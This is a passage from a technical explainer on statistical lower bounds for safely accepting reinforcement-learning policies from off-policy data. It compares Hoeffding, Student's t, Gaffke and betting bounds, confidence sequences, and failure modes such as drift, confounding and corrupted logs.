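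That 0.6% is not the error rate of the bounds. Suppose a candidate's true return is 0.80, the baseline is 0.30, and the procedure reports L = 0.85. The bound is wrong, but accepting the candidate is right. Only a candidate below the baseline can lead to a wrong acceptance, and the search may have proposed few of those. If the initial policy leaves plenty of room for improvement, a bound could be wrong much more than 5% of the time and still cause almost no harmful switches in an experiment like this.

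These amounts of data look small compared with what conservative policy iteration needs. That older algorithm has a theoretical guarantee that each change improves the policy. On the grid, Thomas and colleagues found that it would need more than the roughly 1,400 trajectories covered by their plots to make a single change.

### A contextual bandit comparison from 2024

In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura (2024) simulated single decisions instead of trajectories. Each decision has ten possible actions and a reward of 0 or 1. They computed 95% lower bounds for a learned policy from logs of 400 to 12,800 decisions, using Hoeffding's inequality, empirical Bernstein and Student's t.

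They also varied how strongly the behaviour policy favoured good actions. It ranged from choosing all ten actions equally often to choosing a poor action up to e²⁰ (about 500 million) times less often than the best one, which allows enormous importance weights.

Hoeffding's bound and empirical Bernstein never exceeded the true value. Student's t gave the tightest bound, with an error rate of around 5%. Its advantage was greatest when the largest possible weight was high. In the most extreme setting, the two exact bounds were too low to appear on the plot.

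Part of Hoeffding's disadvantage comes from the formula that Saito and Nomura used:

margin = w_max √(2 ln(2/δ) / n),

where w_max is the largest importance weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, the one-sided inequality needs only w_max √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), which is less than half as large at δ = 0.05. The t bound would still have been tighter. The standard deviation of values between 0 and w_max is at most about half of w_max, so with logs of this size, t subtracts at most about 0.82 w_max/√n, compared with 1.22 w_max/√n for the correct Hoeffding margin.

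The simulation shows that t beats two exact bounds that depend on the largest possible weight. It doesn't show that t beats exact bounds in general, because it leaves out truncation, betting and Gaffke's bound.

### How far newer exact bounds have closed the gap

In the running example with 100 trajectories, the best exact bound that Thomas tested is 0.490, which is 0.110 below the sample mean. The t bound is only 0.033 below the mean. Gaffke's bound is 0.040 below it, so it closes about nine tenths of the gap between Thomas's best exact bound and the t bound.

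Betting has improved too. In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) observe that the usual strategy wastes wealth. To reject a possible value m at the 95% level, the gambler must reach a wealth of 20, and ending with more than that has no benefit. In the running example, the gambler ended the game for m = 0.55 with about 19, so that value was narrowly not rejected.

Their gambler recalculates the stake before every return from two quantities: how many returns remain, and how many times the current wealth still has to multiply to reach the target. The stake is

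λ = √(2 ln(target / current wealth) / (returns remaining × estimated average of (X − m)²)),

with a cap. After losses, the gambler bets more aggressively, and on reaching the target, the gambler stops.

This reduces conservatism because the test can use all the error its guarantee permits. If m is the true mean and the game is fair, the gambler's expected final wealth is 1. If the gambler always ends with either nothing or exactly 20, the probability of ending with 20 must be 1/20, so the test wrongly rejects the true mean exactly 5% of the time.

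The gambler sometimes ends with an amount between zero and the target of 20. Voráček and Orabona then add a final fair gamble, which, for example, turns 19 into 20 with probability 0.95 and into zero otherwise. This keeps the guarantee, but two engineers with the same data can get different bounds. The gamble usually makes little difference, because with the recalculated stakes the game already tends to end near zero or at the target.

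Voráček and Orabona compared lower bounds on beta-distributed values, with samples of 10, 50 and 500 and 1,000 repetitions per setting. The results depended on the direction of the skew:

- When the long tail was below the mean, t was tighter than STaR-Bets, but it was wrong clearly more than 5% of the time.
- When the long tail was above the mean, STaR-Bets was usually tighter than t.
- As the samples grew, the two became almost identical.

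In most settings, the error rate of STaR-Bets was statistically indistinguishable from 5%, whereas the earlier betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas was almost never wrong. STaR-Bets was also tighter than the method of Phan and colleagues on samples of 10 to 50, the sizes they designed their method for.

These results are better than what has been proved. For the version without recalculated stakes, Voráček and Orabona prove only the same large-sample margin as for the earlier betting bound, 2.45 standard errors at the 95% level. They prove that recalculating never loosens bounds such as Hoeffding's, but how much it helps is an open question. Gaffke's bound, by contrast, provably becomes as tight as the normal approximation in large samples.

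For importance-weighted rewards, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, developed a betting bound that needs neither an upper limit nor a choice of stake. It divides the initial wealth among all constant stakes. The version in their experiments approximates this by finding the best constant stake in hindsight and raising the target from 1/δ to

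√(3.14 (n + 1)) / δ.

With δ = 0.05, the target rises from 20 to about 360 for 100 decisions and to about 11,200 for 100,000. In large samples the margin grows with the square root of the target's logarithm, so at 100,000 decisions it is about 1.8 times as large as it would be if we knew the ideal stake and fixed it in advance.

Ryu and colleagues used the betting bound to choose among 48 learned policies on three data sets, with three amounts of training data and 50 runs for each combination. They compared it with logarithmic smoothing and empirical Bernstein. The betting bound chose the best policies on average in five of the nine combinations and was statistically tied with the best method in the other four. Empirical Bernstein had the highest average in two of those four, so a loose bound can still rank policies well. The result is therefore weak evidence about which bound would come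 closest to J(π) in a safety test.

Older bounds remain in use partly because their formulas are convenient. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes replacing empirical Bernstein with betting, which it says is often tighter for skewed, importance-weighted estimates. But only one of the three parts of its main theorem carries over to betting, because the other two need limits on both sides of the estimate. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents Hoeffding's bound and empirical Bernstein.

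None of these newer comparisons repeats the 2015 tests on long trajectories. The gap has clearly narrowed for returns between 0 and 1. With large importance weights, the evidence comes mainly from problems with a single decision and from calculations such as the twenty-advertisement example, where Gaffke's bound was tighter than the t bound.

### Why average tightness can mislead

A bound can look tight because it is too high too often. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time and an engineer has 100 trajectories, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For such returns, Gaffke's bound is the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound:

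| | Student's t | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|
| L with 95 successes | 0.914 | 0.898 |
| L with 98 successes | 0.957 | 0.938 |
| Error rate | 11.8% | 3.7% |

The t bound is about 0.016 higher than Gaffke's on average, so it would look better in a plot of average bounds. But with 98 successes, the t bound is wrong because it exceeds the true value of 0.95, while Gaffke's bound does not.

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same error rate. In this example, raising the t bound's nominal confidence level from 95% to about 98.2% lowers its error rate to 3.7%, the same as Gaffke's. With 95 successes, the t bound is then 0.903, about 0.006 above Gaffke's bound, so nearly two thirds of its apparent advantage came from its higher error rate. An engineer can't make this adjustment with real data, because it requires knowing the true return.

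The average bound can also make a method look more cautious than it is, because a few extremely low bounds can pull the average down without making the others safer.

Voráček and Orabona avoid both problems by plotting the cumulative distribution of the lower bounds from their 1,000 repetitions, which gives the share of bounds below each value. The curve's height at the true mean shows how often the bound was valid. The part to the left of the mean shows how loose the valid bounds were, and the part to the right shows how large the errors were. The size of the errors matters for a safety test because only a bound that is far too high can make the test accept a much worse policy.

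## What changes when the policy is chosen from the data or the test is repeated?

The guarantee Pr(L ≤ J(π)) ≥ 1 − δ applies to one policy and one sample. The engineer has to fix the policy before seeing the returns and compute L once, at a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. Learning algorithms tend to break both conditions, because they search the data for the best-looking policy and try again when a test fails.

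### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose a program computes L for every policy it can represent, picks the policy with the highest L, and accepts it if that L reaches the baseline. In preliminary experiments, Thomas found that this approach had error rates far above δ. It is like forming a scientific hypothesis from a data set and then testing it on the same data.

Exact and approximate bounds both fail when the policy is chosen from the data, because every derivation assumes that the Xᵢ average J(π) over repeated data sets. This is true of any policy fixed in advance but not of one selected by a search, which usually won partly because its Xᵢ happened to be high. The bootstrap doesn't account for this, since it resamples the selected policy's returns without repeating the search.

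If k policies are all worse than the baseline, the learner makes an error when any of them passes the test, which can happen with probability up to kδ. The probability gets that high only if no two errors ever occur together. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 64% for 20 policies at δ = 0.05. Errors on a shared log usually overlap more than independent errors do.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each of the k policies at level δ/k, so that the error probabilities add up to at most δ. The other is to split the data. Thomas and colleagues use one fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate and test it once on the remaining four fifths. The candidate is fixed before the test data are used, so the original guarantee applies however the candidate was chosen.

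In the running example with 100 returns, the t bound for the chosen policy would be:

| Procedure | L |
|---|---|
| One policy, named in advance | 0.567 |
| 5 policies, each tested at δ/5 | 0.553 |
| 20 policies, each tested at δ/20 | 0.543 |
| 1,000 policies, each tested at δ/1,000 | 0.519 |
| Any number of policies, 20 returns for the search and 80 for the test | 0.563 |

With a baseline of 0.55, the candidate passes after the split but not as one of 20 policies tested on all the data. Splitting gives a tighter bound even when choosing between only two policies. But 20 returns are a poor basis for choosing, so the candidate may be worse than the one chosen using all 100.

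Dividing δ also makes approximate bounds depend more on the extreme tail. At δ/20, a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples takes L from around the fifth-smallest estimate, and the normal approximation has to be accurate much further out. A search over continuous policy parameters covers infinitely many policies, so δ cannot be divided by a finite k.

### Finding a candidate that will pass

Any learning algorithm can supply the candidate, but one that doesn't account for the later test may produce a policy with a high estimated return and little chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues therefore predict the test's lower bound, L, during the search. For the t bound, they use the size of the test set in the formula, and for the bootstrap, they draw resamples of that size. A policy's score is its estimated return if the predicted L reaches the baseline, and the predicted L if it doesn't. This ranks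 policies that are predicted to pass above the rest, and orders those policies by estimated return.

Suppose the test set has 80 trajectories and the baseline is 0.55. Policy A differs a lot from the behaviour policy, and its importance-weighted returns have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Policy B is closer to the behaviour policy, and its returns have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A's predicted bound is 0.514, which is below the baseline, so its score is that bound. B's predicted bound is 0.564, which is above the baseline, so its score is its mean, 0.62. B has the higher score, and the search returns it as the candidate.

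As noted earlier, candidates chosen from few trajectories often fail the test. This overfitting doesn't make the procedure less safe, but it does waste the test. Thomas and colleagues limit overfitting by searching only among mixtures of the initial policy π₀ and a new policy π:

mixed policy = α · π + (1 − α) · π₀.

If π₀ takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture can take it with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. A small α keeps the candidate close to π₀, where the data are most informative, but it also rules out large improvements.

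The program chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into as many as 20 parts. For each candidate α, it optimises the policy on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It keeps the α with the best average score.

In a simplified version of the grid world with 50 trajectories, Thomas found that only the combination of BCa and cross-validation ever changed the policy. With 700 trajectories, cross-validation still helped the truncation bound a lot, but it made BCa slightly worse because overfitting was no longer a problem for BCa and cross-validation sometimes kept the candidate policy closer to π₀ than necessary.

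### Learning in rounds

A learner that has found one improvement can collect data with the new policy and look for another. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm for this Daedalus, after the father in Greek mythology who told Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only π₀, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated return for a fixed number of trajectories.
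2. Add one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Choose a candidate from the training set and test it on the test set.
4. If it passes and its estimated return is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

After a failed test, the test set stays as it is, so the next candidate faces the old and new trajectories together.

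Thomas and colleagues (2015) stated that each round adds a policy worse than the baseline with probability at most δ, and that the probability of at least one such error in k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the second bound to kδ, the figure already in the dissertation. The mountain-car plots cover about 900 trajectories in batches of 50, or 18 rounds, so at δ = 0.05 the correction raises the bound from 10% to 90%.

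The corrected limit is the sum of the rounds' error probabilities, and may be higher than necessary. Thomas left open whether the smaller limit 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ would also be valid for Daedalus, whose rounds share training data. It is valid for an exact bound if every test uses only new trajectories, because each test then errs with probability at most δ whatever happened earlier. Even this smaller limit is 60% for 18 rounds.

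An engineer who wants a total error probability of δ over an unlimited number of rounds can test round k at level δ/(k(k + 1)), since these levels add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, the tenth round has a level of about 0.00045, and the normal approximation's margin is about twice as large as at 0.05.

Thomas and colleagues recommend and test a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. The batch-by-batch results in the previous section come from this variant. Its test set keeps growing, which tightens the bounds, but the guarantee is no longer exact. A test result affects which policy runs next, and that policy produces new training data that shape the next candidate. The program then tests this candidate partly on the old test data.

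Thomas expects this effect to be small, because each test returns only a yes or no. He expects the truncation bound, when used, to be conservative enough to more than offset it. That is plausible, and the low error rates in the experiments are consistent with it, but nobody has proved a limit on the effect. Until the first change of policy, Daedalus2 with the truncation bound is safe in the exact sense, because all the data come from π₀.

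Tests are also repeated when a learner trains entirely on data from another policy. In each round, the method in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) requests a new batch of data, trains the learned policy further, and uses new test data to compute a bootstrap lower bound on its return. It stops as soon as the bound exceeds the estimated return of the policy that supplied the data.

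In one mountain-car experiment, each batch had 300 trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for testing. With Double DQN as the learning algorithm, two of the three bootstrap methods detected an improvement by the fourth round. The third, which used weighted importance sampling, never detected one, although the learned policy was better.

Radi and colleagues use new test data to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. This keeps each test valid by itself, apart from the bootstrap's error, but the learner can still be tested up to ten times. If its policy's return stayed just below the baseline throughout, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly approve it is about 40%. The published curves average 40 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would have stopped too early.

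### Testing after every trajectory

A similar problem arises with a single fixed policy. Suppose L is just below the baseline, so the engineer collects more data and computes it again. The final sample size now depends on the earlier results, and L could be too high at either check. With normally distributed returns, checking at 100 trajectories and again at 200 raises the probability of at least one error from 5% to about 8%. Checking after every trajectory from the 100th to the 10,000th raises it to nearly 40%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a bound set a fixed multiple of the standard error below the sample mean is certain to exceed the true expected return eventually.

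A confidence sequence is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that satisfies

Pr( Lₙ ≤ J(π) for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary bound satisfies Pr(Lₙ ≤ J(π)) ≥ 1 − δ separately for each n. With a confidence sequence, the probability that any of the bounds exceeds J(π) is at most δ. The engineer can therefore look at the results after every trajectory, stop when the bound reaches the baseline, or continue after a disappointing result. The highest bound so far is also valid, so the engineer never has to lower the reported bound as new data arrive.

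The betting construction produces such a sequence because, as Jean Ville proved in 1939, a gambler's wealth in a fair game has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. When there is no final sample size n, the usual stake formula replaces n with t ln(1 + t), where t is the number of returns so far.

A confidence sequence has a wider margin than an ordinary bound. If returns are normal with a known standard deviation, a method that Herbert Robbins published in 1970 gives a 95% lower confidence sequence about 2.8 standard errors below the mean at the sample size for which the user tunes it, and about 3.3 at a hundred times that size. An ordinary bound is 1.64 standard errors below the mean. In the running example, L would be about 0.545 instead of 0.567, and the candidate would need about 120 trajectories to pass instead of 46. But a much better candidate can pass early, and the user can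 keep collecting data on one that narrowly fails.

Asymptotic confidence sequences are often narrower and easier to compute than nonasymptotic ones, but their error rate approaches δ only as monitoring starts at larger sample sizes.

### Confidence sequences from another policy's data

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, developed confidence sequences for contextual bandits with importance weights. Their gambler can bet on two things at once, that the weights average more or less than 1 and that the weighted returns average more or less than m. Each decision multiplies the wealth by

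1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wG − m).

Betting on the weights can help even though they always average 1 in the long run. When large weights turn up too often by chance, the weighted returns are usually too high as well, and the bet on the weights can offset the bet on the returns. In simulations with up to 100,000 decisions, the coverage of the sequence with both bets approached the nominal 95% from above, while the sequence without the bet on the weights stayed more conservative. Only the version with both bets requires a known limit on the weights.

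Confidence sequences can be used for "gated deployment". The current policy keeps running while a program uses that policy's data to compute a confidence sequence for J(new) − J(current). The new policy takes over once the lower bound is above zero, and the engineer discards the new policy if the upper bound falls below zero.

In a test on handwritten digits, the new policy was better by about 0.17. At the 99% level, the off-policy sequence detected this after 657 decisions. An experiment that ran both policies needed only 440 decisions, 220 for each policy, because its rewards varied less. But if the new policy had been worse, that experiment would have exposed about 220 cases to it, while gated deployment would have exposed none.

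Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, also allow the behaviour policy to change as it learns. Their sequences need no limit on the weights and can use doubly robust terms. Earlier, an over-optimistic reward model made the t bound fail because a few rare terms were far below zero. Waudby-Smith and colleagues cap the model's prediction so that no term can be below −k, where k is chosen in advance or from earlier data. A larger k means the gambler has to make smaller bets, which loosens the bound at first, but it allows the bound to make better use of an accurate model later.

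If the weighted rewards have a finite variance, the width of one of these confidence sequences shrinks in proportion to √(ln ln t / t). An ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and the extra factor of √(ln ln t) grows very slowly. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses these sequences to identify the best policy.

### Sequential comparison of robot policies

Robot trials take time and staff, so stopping them early is especially useful. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compare the success rates of two policies. When they reran Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample test, after every simulated trial, its error rate exceeded the nominal 5%.

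Their own method, STEP, requires the engineer to set a maximum number of trials in advance. It spreads δ evenly over them and calculates beforehand which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial. They compared it with SAVI, which remains valid however long the trials continue, and with an older method by Tze Leung Lai that relies on the normal approximation. The table shows how many trials per policy each method needed:

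| Task | Success rates | Trials available per policy | STEP | SAVI | Lai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 | 192 | 125 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 | 417 |

Unlimited validity makes SAVI only slightly less efficient when the difference is large, but much less efficient when it is small. Lai's method does well when success rates are near 50%, where the normal approximation is good, and badly in the cube task, where nearly every trial fails.

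STEP handles only success and failure. The partial-credit comparisons described earlier used N-SCORE, a betting method for any bounded score. Each pair of trials multiplies the wealth by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is the stake. Snyder and colleagues report up to 70% fewer trials than with a fixed sample, based on five simulated tasks with 200 planned trials per policy. The saving would have been smaller if fewer trials had been planned. They also note that betting methods leave part of the permitted error unused, which is one reason STEP is faster for comparing success rates.

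Ranking several policies combines repeated testing with multiple comparisons. Fifteen policies form 105 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction leaves each pair less than 1% of δ. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar division but passes each decided comparison's share of δ to the undecided ones. It also runs more trials of the policies whose comparisons currently have the largest shares. The probability of any wrong ordering stays at or below δ.

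AnyRank took about half as many trials as Bonferroni with four real robot policies. In simulations that allowed up to 5,000 trials per policy, it needed 3,259 trials instead of 5,191 to rank ten policies, but 1,554 instead of 1,683 to rank five. The initial division of δ can use predictions from a simulator, and poor predictions don't invalidate the ranking. In one experiment, the predictions were almost unrelated to real performance (a correlation of 0.05), and AnyRank needed about as many trials as it did without predictions.

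## When do all three methods fail together?

Every bound described so far assumes that the sample gives reliable information about J(π). If it doesn't, even an exact bound can be wrong almost every time, and more data can make an error more likely.

### When the environment changes

The sample comes from the past, but the engineer wants to know how the policy will do in the future. In one of Thomas's two examples, a robot wears out, so a controller may do worse today than it did in the old data. In the other, bacteria become resistant to a drug, so old patient records make the drug look better than it now is.

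Suppose the candidate in the running example gets steadily worse while the engineer collects its 100 trajectories, and its expected return falls from 0.65 to 0.55. The average over the period is 0.60, so the t bound exceeds the final 0.55 about 80% of the time. With 1,000 trajectories from the same period, it does so practically always, because the margin shrinks while the drift stays the same. Gaffke's exact bound would then be about 0.589, which is also too high. If the environment improves instead, the bound is too low, which is safe. If the change affects the current policy equally, a bound on the difference between the two policies can still be right.

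Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, measured the damage on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests follow a seasonal cycle. Thomas is one of the authors. They compared a standard safety test, which assumes a fixed environment, with a forecasting method called SPIN. The table shows how often each approach violated the safety requirement when the target was at most 5%:

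| Speed of change | Standard test | SPIN | Forecasting without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The standard test did worst when the change was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster change makes the estimates more variable, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test keeps the old policy more often.

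SPIN computes an importance-weighted return for each past episode, fits a smooth curve to these values over time, and extends the curve into the future. To measure the uncertainty, it flips the signs of the curve's errors at random, refits the curve, and repeats this many times (the "wild bootstrap"). It accepts a candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's future return is above the upper bound on the current policy's. The guarantee is asymptotic and requires performance to change smoothly, so it doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a robot breaking an arm. Forecasting also reduced the gains in the fixed environment, where SPIN's average improvement was 0.62 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.85 for the standard test.

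*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses changes that recur regularly, such as weekly and seasonal patterns. To predict how a music recommender will do next Saturday, its estimator can reweight the data from past Saturdays and use a reward model to adjust for other differences. The estimator gives a point estimate, not a confidence bound. An engineer could compute an ordinary bound from the Saturdays alone, but would still have to assume that one Saturday is like another, and with a seventh of the data the margin would be about 2.6 times as wide.

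*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives older calibration data less weight to account for gradual drift among hospital patients. It also alternates between the new method and standard care so that some of the calibration data are recent. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses language models to write inventory policies. It tests candidate policies by replaying past data and adds a margin for the largest expected mismatch between replay and deployment.

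No method works without some limit on how the environment changes, because otherwise the future return could be anything, whatever the log contains. Even a small limit may not help much. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy's return can move when the transition probabilities change slightly between episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total change of 0.001 in these probabilities could shift the expected return by about 5% of its full range in a single episode. They therefore assume that the return itself changes smoothly.

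### Trajectories that are not independent

Suppose the 100 trajectories come from ten patients, with ten trajectories each, and each patient's ten returns are identical. The engineer then has only ten independent observations, so the true standard error is about three times what the formula gives. The t bound would be too high about 30% of the time, and Gaffke's bound more than 25% of the time. Hoeffding's wide margin would keep its error rate near 3% in the running example, but for a policy whose return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, Hoeffding's bound would be too high 17% of the time.

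The remedy is to average each patient's returns and treat the ten averages as the sample. Sometimes the shared cause is less obvious, such as a website outage that affects everyone who visits on the same day, and the returns should then be averaged by day. Adaptively collected data are also dependent, although betting bounds can handle them.

### Wrong behaviour probabilities

Suppose the behaviour policy β takes an action with probability 0.02 and the evaluation policy π always takes it. The action succeeds 40% of the time, so J(π) = 0.4. A logged success should have a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. If the log wrongly records the probability as 0.01, the weight is 100, and the weighted returns average 0.8.

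For a log of 10,000 decisions, Gaffke's bound would typically be about 0.66. A safety test with a baseline of 0.55 would accept this policy in about nine logs out of ten.

Recording the probability as 0.04 would halve the weight and make the bound too low, which is safe. But a search for high-scoring policies tends to favour actions whose recorded probabilities are too low. Splitting the data doesn't prevent this, because the same mistake affects both parts. The errors also multiply across steps, so if every recorded probability is 10% too low, a twenty-step weight is about eight times too large.

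The average weight also helps reveal this problem, since it would be about 2 instead of 1. The best remedy is to record each probability when the system makes the decision. If only estimates are available and returns are non-negative, the engineer can use upper confidence limits for the probabilities of the logged actions. These make the weights smaller, so the lower bound stays valid as long as the limits hold. The engineer can divide δ between the two sources of error.

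Oddly, an estimated probability can give a better estimate of J than the true one. In the earlier advertising log, chance gave A to 550 visitors and B to 450, with 55 and 9 clicks. The true probabilities of 0.5 led to an estimate of 0.101. The observed frequencies give

(55 × 0.9/0.55 + 9 × 0.1/0.45) / 1,000 = 0.092,

which equals J(π), because they correct for the uneven split.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimating the behaviour policy lowers the large-sample variance of ordinary importance sampling. Letting the estimate depend on a longer history lowers the variance further, even if the true policy uses only the current state, but increases the bias in small samples. The proof assumes that the fitted model can represent the true policy, and the result concerns the accuracy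 of the estimate, not the error rate of a lower bound. If every weight depends on frequencies from the whole log, the weighted returns are no longer independent, so the exact guarantees don't apply. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities may lead to more safety violations.

### Actions the behaviour policy never takes

As noted earlier, a lower bound stays valid when β never takes some of π's actions, as long as returns are non-negative. The proof by Thomas and colleagues separates the trajectories that β can produce from those it can't:

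E[wG] = Σ Pr(τ | π) · G(τ), summed over trajectories that β can produce

= J(π) − Σ Pr(τ | π) · G(τ), summed over trajectories that β cannot produce.

With non-negative returns, the subtracted sum is at least 0, so E[wG] ≤ J(π).

With negative returns, the subtracted sum can be negative, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose that with probability 0.7 π takes an action that β also takes, for a return of 0.5, and otherwise takes one that β never takes, for a return of −1. Then J(π) = 0.05, but the weighted returns average 0.35. Rescaling returns from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 prevents this overestimate, because it in effect gives every missing trajectory the worst possible return. The two returns become 0.75 and 0, and J(π) and the weighted average are both 0.525.

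This makes the bound loose. If π chooses an action that β never takes with probability 0.1 at each of twenty steps, β can produce only about 12% of π's trajectories. The expected weighted return is then at most about 0.12, however large the log is. The engineer can avoid this by searching only among policies that the log covers, or by keeping some randomness in the policy that collects the data. Chandak and colleagues reward randomness during the search because an accepted candidate becomes the next behaviour policy.

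### Hidden causes

Importance weighting also assumes that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and its result. This is often false for hospital records. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) discusses sepsis, where an undiagnosed heart condition can delay antibiotics and make the patient more likely to die. If the log omits the heart condition, early antibiotics look more effective than they are.

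*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through an example with engines of two hidden grades, equally common. If the operator keeps an engine running, it degrades with probability 0.3 or 0.7, depending on its grade. The operator keeps the better grade 25% of the time and the worse grade 75% of the time. Among the engines that stay in use, the observed rate is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6,

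although a policy that kept every engine would see a rate of 0.5. The log therefore makes keeping engines look worse than it is, and a lower bound would be safe. But an operator who can hear which engines are sound would do the opposite and keep the better ones. The observed rate would then be 0.4, and the bound could be too high. More data would only make the wrong rate more precise.

Choosing actions at random, with known probabilities that depend only on logged information, removes hidden confounding. When that isn't possible, researchers ask how strong the confounding could be. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) assume that a hidden cause changes the odds of a treatment by at most a factor Γ. If patients with the same record get a treatment half the time and Γ is 2, the true probability for any one patient lies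 between 1/3 and 2/3. Hess and colleagues derive the tightest range for a policy's value under this limit, and extend the method to improvement over a baseline such as standard care. The user has to choose Γ from knowledge of the field, because it can't be estimated from the data.

The problem is much harder for long trajectories. Namkoong and colleagues show that a hidden cause with a small influence on every decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They get useful bounds by assuming that the hidden cause affects only one decision, such as the first choice about antibiotics.

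Some bounds need no limit on hidden causes. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) develops such bounds for sequences of decisions, building on work by Manski. For a single decision, Manski's idea is to count the actual return when the doctor did what π would have done, and 0 otherwise. If the doctor and π agree for 60% of patients and the average return among those patients is 0.7, then J(π) is at least 0.42, before allowing for sampling error. This bound may be far below the true value.

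### Corrupted records

Large weights also give individual records a lot of influence. In the earlier example with 10,000 decisions, but with the correct weight of 50, a typical log contains the action 200 times, with 80 successes, and Gaffke's bound is about 0.33. If a fault records 50 of the 120 failures as successes, the bound rises to about 0.56 and the policy passes a baseline of 0.55. Those 50 records are 0.5% of the log, and with weights of 1 they would change the average by only 0.005.

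Truncation helps somewhat, since a single record can add at most c/n to the truncated mean. Engineers can also check the records with the largest weighted returns by hand. If they can assume that at most m records are wrong, they can set the m largest weighted returns to 0 before computing Gaffke's bound. The result is then no higher than the bound from the correct records, so it remains valid.

### What the expected return leaves out

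A correct bound on J(π) can still lead engineers to approve a harmful policy if the reward measures the wrong thing. Thomas quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1964 that machines give "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". For example, a policy that maximises clicks may annoy customers, and a valid lower bound on clicks doesn't measure that annoyance. If engineers anticipate complaints and can measure them, they can put a separate bound on them.

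Even with the right reward, J(π) is an average. A policy that always returns 0.6 has almost the same expected return as one that returns 0.606 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest. If a return of 0 means that a patient dies, the second policy is much worse.

When bad trajectories are rare, it is better to bound a different quantity, such as the probability that a run is acceptable. If each return is replaced by 1 when it is acceptable and 0 when it isn't, the expected value is this probability, and all the earlier methods apply. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 is unacceptable takes about 3,000 runs, all of them acceptable.

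Engineers can also bound a quantile of the return. With 100 independent runs of the policy itself, the second-lowest return is an exact 95% lower bound on the 5% quantile, because the chance that fewer than two runs fall at or below that quantile is at most 3.7%. They can also bound the average of the worst 5% of returns, known as the conditional value at risk.

### Does normality matter less than drift?

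Thomas and colleagues suggest that assuming the environment doesn't change may cause more error than assuming the sample mean is normally distributed. If so, an exact bound requires extra data but removes only the smaller of the two errors.

Some evidence supports this argument. In the recommender experiment, drift raised the standard test's failure rate from 0 to up to 19.8%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) used a normal-approximation lower bound to test for improvement over a baseline, and its error rate was at most 5% across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions. But the normal approximation can also be the larger problem. In fixed environments, earlier examples had error rates of 11.8% for a policy that succeeds 95% of the time and 61% for importance-weighted costs without rescaling. The argument is therefore reasonable for large samples of rescaled returns without extreme skewness,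 but not in general.

Exact bounds have also become tighter since 2015. In the running example, Gaffke's bound is only 0.007 below the t bound, so it makes sense to remove the smaller error even if drift remains.

To protect against drift, it is better to compute a tight bound and subtract a separate margin, based on how much the policy's return has changed in the past, than to use an older, looser bound. With 100 trajectories, Hoeffding's bound is 0.089 below the t bound, which could absorb a moderate decline. With 10,000 trajectories, the difference is only about 0.009, though the environment may have changed just as much.
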